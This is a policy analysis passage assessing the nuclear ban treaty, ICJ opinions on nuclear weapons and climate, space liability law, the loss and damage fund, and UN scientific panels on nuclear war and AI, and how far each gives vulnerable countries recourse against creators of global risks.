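Supporters of the ban treaty never expected Russia or the United States to join early. According to World Politics Review's *The Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty Is Already Working*, campaigners want to build a stigma against nuclear weapons that might lead to disarmament later. ICAN argues that banned weapons lose their status and then their funding. It also points out that France and China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty decades after first opposing it. That comparison makes the ban's prospects look better than they are, because the older treaty let France and China keep their nuclear weapons.

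*Why do states commit to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons?* tests part of the argument. The study divides 197 states into 14 regional groups and measures the pressure on each state by the share of its regional partners that had signed or joined the treaty before it came into force. Jamaica, for example, faced strong pressure because nine of its 12 partners in the Caribbean Community had signed.

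States under more regional pressure were more likely to commit themselves, but only if they had already made similar promises and did not depend on nuclear weapons for their security. The study counts 44 states that have the weapons or rely on an ally's. The stigma has therefore spread mostly among countries with little to give up. Even among these countries, neighbours may have joined for shared reasons, such as a dislike of nuclear tests in their region, and not because they pressed one another.

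Recent events in Europe are discouraging for the treaty's supporters. Germany and Norway, both NATO members, sent observers to the first two meetings of its parties but not to the third, in 2025. Campaigners often cite the treaty banning anti-personnel mines as a model, but Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left it because they fear a Russian attack.

In June 2022 the parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons condemned all nuclear threats. Five months later the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes Russia, the United States and China, called the use or threat of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". Campaigners reasonably claim some credit for this wording. However, Russia had just made such threats in its war against Ukraine and went on making them.

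ICAN's Melissa Parke also credited the 2026 conference with influencing Britain and France. Britain had opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests the week before, and France expanded its compensation law that week. The timing fits her claim, but British veterans had campaigned for decades, so the conference may only have hastened Britain's decision. These measures would help people already harmed seek redress, but would not reduce the risk of another explosion.

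Another objection, raised by Britain, is that the ban would weaken the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This looks unlikely so far, because the ban requires its members to keep their existing nuclear inspections. Opponents also argue that public shame affects democracies more than dictatorships, so German voters might force American bombs out while Russian weapons stayed where they were. Supporters can reply that fewer bombs in Germany would mean fewer targets there, but whether Germans would be safer depends on how much the bombs deter Russia.

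Wunderlich concedes that no warhead has demonstrably been dismantled because of the treaty. She thinks its value lies in giving test survivors, Indigenous peoples and small states a permanent forum in which to challenge the nuclear powers' idea of security. This is a real gain for people whom diplomats used to ignore, but the nuclear powers do not attend the forum.

### An opinion on nuclear weapons and three failed cases

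The International Court of Justice can rule on a dispute only if both states have accepted its authority to do so. It can also give UN bodies legal opinions without the consent of the states whose conduct is at issue, but these opinions aren't binding.

In July 1996 the court answered a question from the General Assembly about whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The judges found, by 11 votes to 3, that no comprehensive ban existed at the time. They held that using the weapons would generally break the laws of war, but could not decide whether it would be unlawful for a state defending its survival. That part of the opinion passed on the president's casting vote after a 7–7 tie. Three of the seven judges who opposed it did so because they thought nuclear weapons were always unlawful.

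The judges also confirmed that the law of neutrality, which protects countries that take no part in a war, applies to nuclear war. But they didn't settle what this means for a neutral country whose harvest fails because of smoke from a nuclear war elsewhere. They left open whether a state may lawfully use nuclear weapons when its own survival is at stake, though their use might also threaten the survival of people thousands of kilometres away, in Kenya for example.

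All 14 judges agreed that states must pursue disarmament talks in good faith and bring them to a conclusion. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had exploded 67 nuclear devices between 1946 and 1958, tried to enforce this duty by filing cases against all nine nuclear-armed states. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's authority in advance, and the other six did not agree to take part.

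The court dismissed the remaining three cases in October 2016 without considering whether the countries had broken the law. The majority held that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed its claims, because it had not made clear enough to the three states that it opposed their conduct. The vote was 9–7 in the cases against India and Pakistan and 8–8 in the case against Britain, where the president again cast the deciding vote.

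The Marshall Islands could have tried to correct this mistake by sending each government a letter setting out its complaint and then suing again. But in February 2017 Britain changed the terms on which it accepts the court's authority. It now excludes disputes about nuclear disarmament unless the other four nuclear powers in the Non-Proliferation Treaty also consent to the case.

### The climate opinion

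In 2019, law students in the Pacific started a campaign to get the International Court of Justice's opinion on climate change, and the island state of Vanuatu went on to lead it. In July 2025 the judges held unanimously that states have a legal duty to prevent significant harm to the climate and must use all the means they have to do so. A government may break the law by failing to control emissions from private companies, by licensing new oil fields or by subsidising fossil fuels.

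Part of this duty comes from customary law, so it also binds countries outside the climate treaties. The United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026 but still has this customary duty.

A state that breaks the law may have to stop and to compensate the countries it has harmed. To get compensation, a country has to show a sufficiently direct and certain link between the unlawful conduct and the damage. Attribution studies could supply some of this evidence, though the judges left causation to be decided case by case. They also held that a state can be responsible even when many others contributed to the same harm, which weakens the excuse that a country emits only 1 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide.

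The opinion did not find any particular country guilty or order anyone to pay. The United States and China do not accept the court's general authority, so a Pacific state seeking a binding judgment against either would face the same obstacle as the Marshall Islands.

National courts can do more. In January 2026 a Dutch court ruled that the Netherlands had failed to protect the people of Bonaire, a Caribbean island, from climate change. The ruling relied mainly on European human rights law and also drew on the opinion. But Bonaire belongs to the Netherlands, so its residents could sue their own government.

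Foreigners have a harder time winning in court. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer, sued the German energy company RWE over the risk that a melting glacier would flood his house. In May 2025, before the climate opinion, a German appeal court accepted that a large emitter could in principle be liable for such harm abroad. But he lost because the judges put the chance of a flood reaching his house within 30 years at about 1 per cent, which they considered too low. A nuclear or AI risk of that size would be enormous if it threatened everyone, but a court that considers only the risk to each claimant might dismiss it.

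Governments have been slower to act on the opinion. The main agreement from the UN climate summit in Brazil in November 2025 did not mention fossil fuels. Vanuatu then drafted a General Assembly resolution supporting the opinion, and in February 2026 the United States urged other governments to press Vanuatu to withdraw it. Such resolutions do not by themselves oblige any state to cut emissions.

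### Who pays for a fallen satellite?

Under the 1972 Space Liability Convention, a state that launches a satellite must pay for the damage if it falls on someone, even if the state took every possible precaution. This rule, known as strict liability, makes it much easier for a country to claim compensation, because the claimant has to show that the satellite caused the damage but not that the launching state was at fault.

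The injured country makes the claim on behalf of its people through diplomatic channels, normally within a year. The victims don't have to sue in the launching state's courts first. If the two governments can't agree within another year, either may ask for a claims commission. The commission's decision is binding only if both governments have agreed that it will be, so even under this strict rule, compensation depends partly on the launching state's willingness to pay.

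In January 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet spy satellite with a nuclear reactor on board, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris across a large area. Canada spent nearly 14 million Canadian dollars on the search and clean-up and claimed about 6 million from the Soviet Union. In 1981 Canada accepted 3 million, about a fifth of what it had spent, which the Soviet Union paid without admitting liability.

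Both superpowers had agreed to the convention, but they have never made a similar agreement for nuclear war. Each launched satellites and could be hit by the other's, and the likely damage was small compared with their budgets. The Soviet Union had not accepted similar liability for its nuclear power stations. Fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl disaster led Britain to restrict sheep sales from some hill farms for up to 26 years, and the Soviet Union paid no compensation.

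The Marshall Islands had more success getting money for past nuclear tests than stopping future wars. The United States paid $150 million under a settlement that took effect in 1986. The settlement also created a tribunal, which later awarded more than $2 billion for damage to health and land, but the money ran out and most of those awards remain unpaid.

Like other forms of recourse, strict liability can't repair an extinction, or a collapse that destroys the courts or whoever owes the money. It can still help beforehand if the prospect of paying makes people more careful, but this deterrent is weak when the damage could exceed everything the responsible party owns. Suppose a company worth $500 billion runs a 1 per cent risk of a catastrophe that would cost $50 trillion. The expected harm is 0.01 × $50 trillion, or $500 billion. The company can lose only what it has, so its expected payment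 is at most 0.01 × $500 billion, or $5 billion. A $20 billion safety measure that removed the risk would prevent $500 billion in expected harm, but the company could expect to save at least $15 billion by skipping it.

The American legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts charge AI developers extra for small accidents that came close to being much worse. If the same carelessness causes 1,000 small accidents for every $50 trillion catastrophe, the company would pay an extra $50 billion for each small accident. This would give its directors a reason to take more care while the company still exists to be sued. However, no court could estimate the ratio reliably, and a catastrophe might happen without any smaller accidents first. Compulsory insurance would help with moderate disasters, but no insurer could cover a loss of $50 trillion.

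### A fund without liability

Rich countries have long resisted the idea that they owe compensation for climate change. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, they stated that its article on loss and damage provides no basis for liability. In 2022, governments agreed to create a fund for loss and damage, which relies on voluntary contributions.

By late 2025 governments had pledged a little under $800 million to the fund and paid in roughly half of it. The fund invited its first funding requests that November, offering $250 million in total, and had not yet paid for any projects. The pledges equal about 0.003 per cent of the $28 trillion in heat losses that Callahan and Mankin attribute to 111 fossil-fuel companies. Developing countries hold 14 of the 26 seats on the fund's board, so they have more say over how it spends its money than over how much it receives.

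### Scientists with a United Nations mandate

In December 2024 the General Assembly created an independent panel of 21 scientists to study the effects of nuclear war. Ireland and New Zealand, both parties to the ban treaty, led the proposal. France, Russia and Britain voted against it. The panel is to examine physical and social effects from the first days to decades later, and from the target area to the whole planet. It is due to report in 2027. The last comprehensive UN study of this kind appeared in the late 1980s.

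Britain argued that the world already knows such a war would be devastating. That is true, but a government in Nairobi can't work out from that how much grain to store or which imports would probably stop first. A good report could help exposed countries prepare even if no nuclear power changed its policy. The panel has the same gaps in knowledge as the National Academies had, so it will probably narrow some estimates and leave others very wide.

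The Assembly created a similar body for AI in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel mainly produces a yearly summary of existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, in which it may not tell governments what to do.

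The panel's mandate excludes military uses, so it can't assess AI in nuclear command systems, which the ban treaty's parties warned about. It also depends heavily on what others disclose, so it could not have known about the break-in at Services Australia before OpenAI told anyone.

Its reports go to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting open to all UN members, which companies, researchers and campaigners also attend. The Assembly scheduled the first for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. For many countries, it is the only regular intergovernmental meeting about AI they can attend as equals, but it cannot make rules.

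Scientific reports can gain influence over time. The UN's climate panel, founded in 1988, had no authority over emissions, but the judges relied on its findings in their 2025 opinion. The AI panel might one day provide evidence for a court in the same way, but this took the climate panel 37 years, and frontier AI models change every few months.

### What campaigners asked for in New Delhi

On 18 February 2026 about 50 people, mostly from civil-society groups in Asia, Africa and Latin America, met in New Delhi alongside an international AI summit. *AI Governance from the South* (S. and Sanjay, 2026) sets out their demands. S. and Sanjay both work for IT for Change, an Indian organisation that helped to run the meeting.

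Most proposals for AI "red lines" forbid particular uses, such as building weapons of mass destruction. The New Delhi groups also wanted "baselines", conditions that companies must meet throughout the production of an AI system, from mining the metals to deploying the model. Breaking a baseline would itself cross a red line. Their main demands covered four subjects:

- **Markets:** fair access to computing power and data, rules that stop dominant companies from shutting out rivals, and help for poorer countries to build their own systems.
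- **Work:** labour rights for everyone who helps to produce AI, including the right to refuse traumatic material without losing their livelihood.
- **Environment:** audited figures for energy and water use, and the consent of local communities before anyone builds a data centre.
- **Democracy:** bans on mass surveillance, on deepfakes meant to mislead voters, and on AI weapons that remove human accountability.

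The most practical proposal would make an AI company and its subcontractors jointly liable for violations of workers' rights. S. and Sanjay describe how Meta moved content moderation from Kenya to Ghana after lawsuits and bad publicity, while keeping similar labour practices. Joint liability would make such moves less useful, because workers could sue the lead company wherever it hired the contractor. Like the Space Liability Convention, it would assign responsibility to a party that can pay.

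Other demands are much harder to apply. A ban on market structures that concentrate technology in a few companies would need a regulator with power over Nvidia and Google, and the brief doesn't identify one. A single community with the right to refuse a data centre would gain control over local water and land, but it might also block a project that the rest of the country needs.

The brief criticises "AI safety" for focusing on technical and often speculative risks and neglecting existing inequalities. The groups' complaint is understandable, since a Kenyan moderator who watches violent videos all day is already suffering. But the brief proposes no limit on the capabilities of frontier models and no role for exposed countries in approving dangerous training. If the most serious warnings are right, a company could meet every labour and environmental baseline and still build a model that kills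 the workers those baselines protect. The participants were unelected campaigners and researchers, so their demands don't establish what people in their countries want.

### Norms, information, money and limits

| Result | Norms | Information | Money | Binding limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear ban treaty | A stronger taboo, mainly among states without the weapons | A forum for test survivors | Voluntary offers of help; no fund yet | Only on parties, none of them nuclear-armed |
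| 1996 nuclear opinion | Use is generally unlawful; disarmament talks must reach a result | Little | None | None |
| Marshall Islands cases | Publicity for the duty to disarm | Little | None | None |
| 2025 climate opinion | A duty to prevent climate harm, including from fossil fuels | Endorses the UN climate panel's science | A legal basis for claims | None by itself, but courts can apply the law it sets out |
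| Space Liability Convention | Whoever launches must pay | Little | 3 million Canadian dollars for Cosmos 954 | A duty to pay, but no limit on launches |
| Loss and damage fund | Richer countries should help, without admitting liability | Little | Under $800 million pledged by late 2025 | None |
| UN nuclear panel | Little so far | Report due in 2027 | None | None |
| UN AI panel and Global Dialogue | Discussion among all members | Yearly reports, excluding military AI | None | None |

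The last column is nearly empty because a binding rule usually needs the consent of the state it restrains, while an opinion, a study or a declaration needs only a majority. Exposed countries often have a majority, but they obtain more when a body with power over the creator takes up their case, as the Dutch court did for Bonaire, or when the creator wants something from them, as Meta wanted access to Brazil's market.
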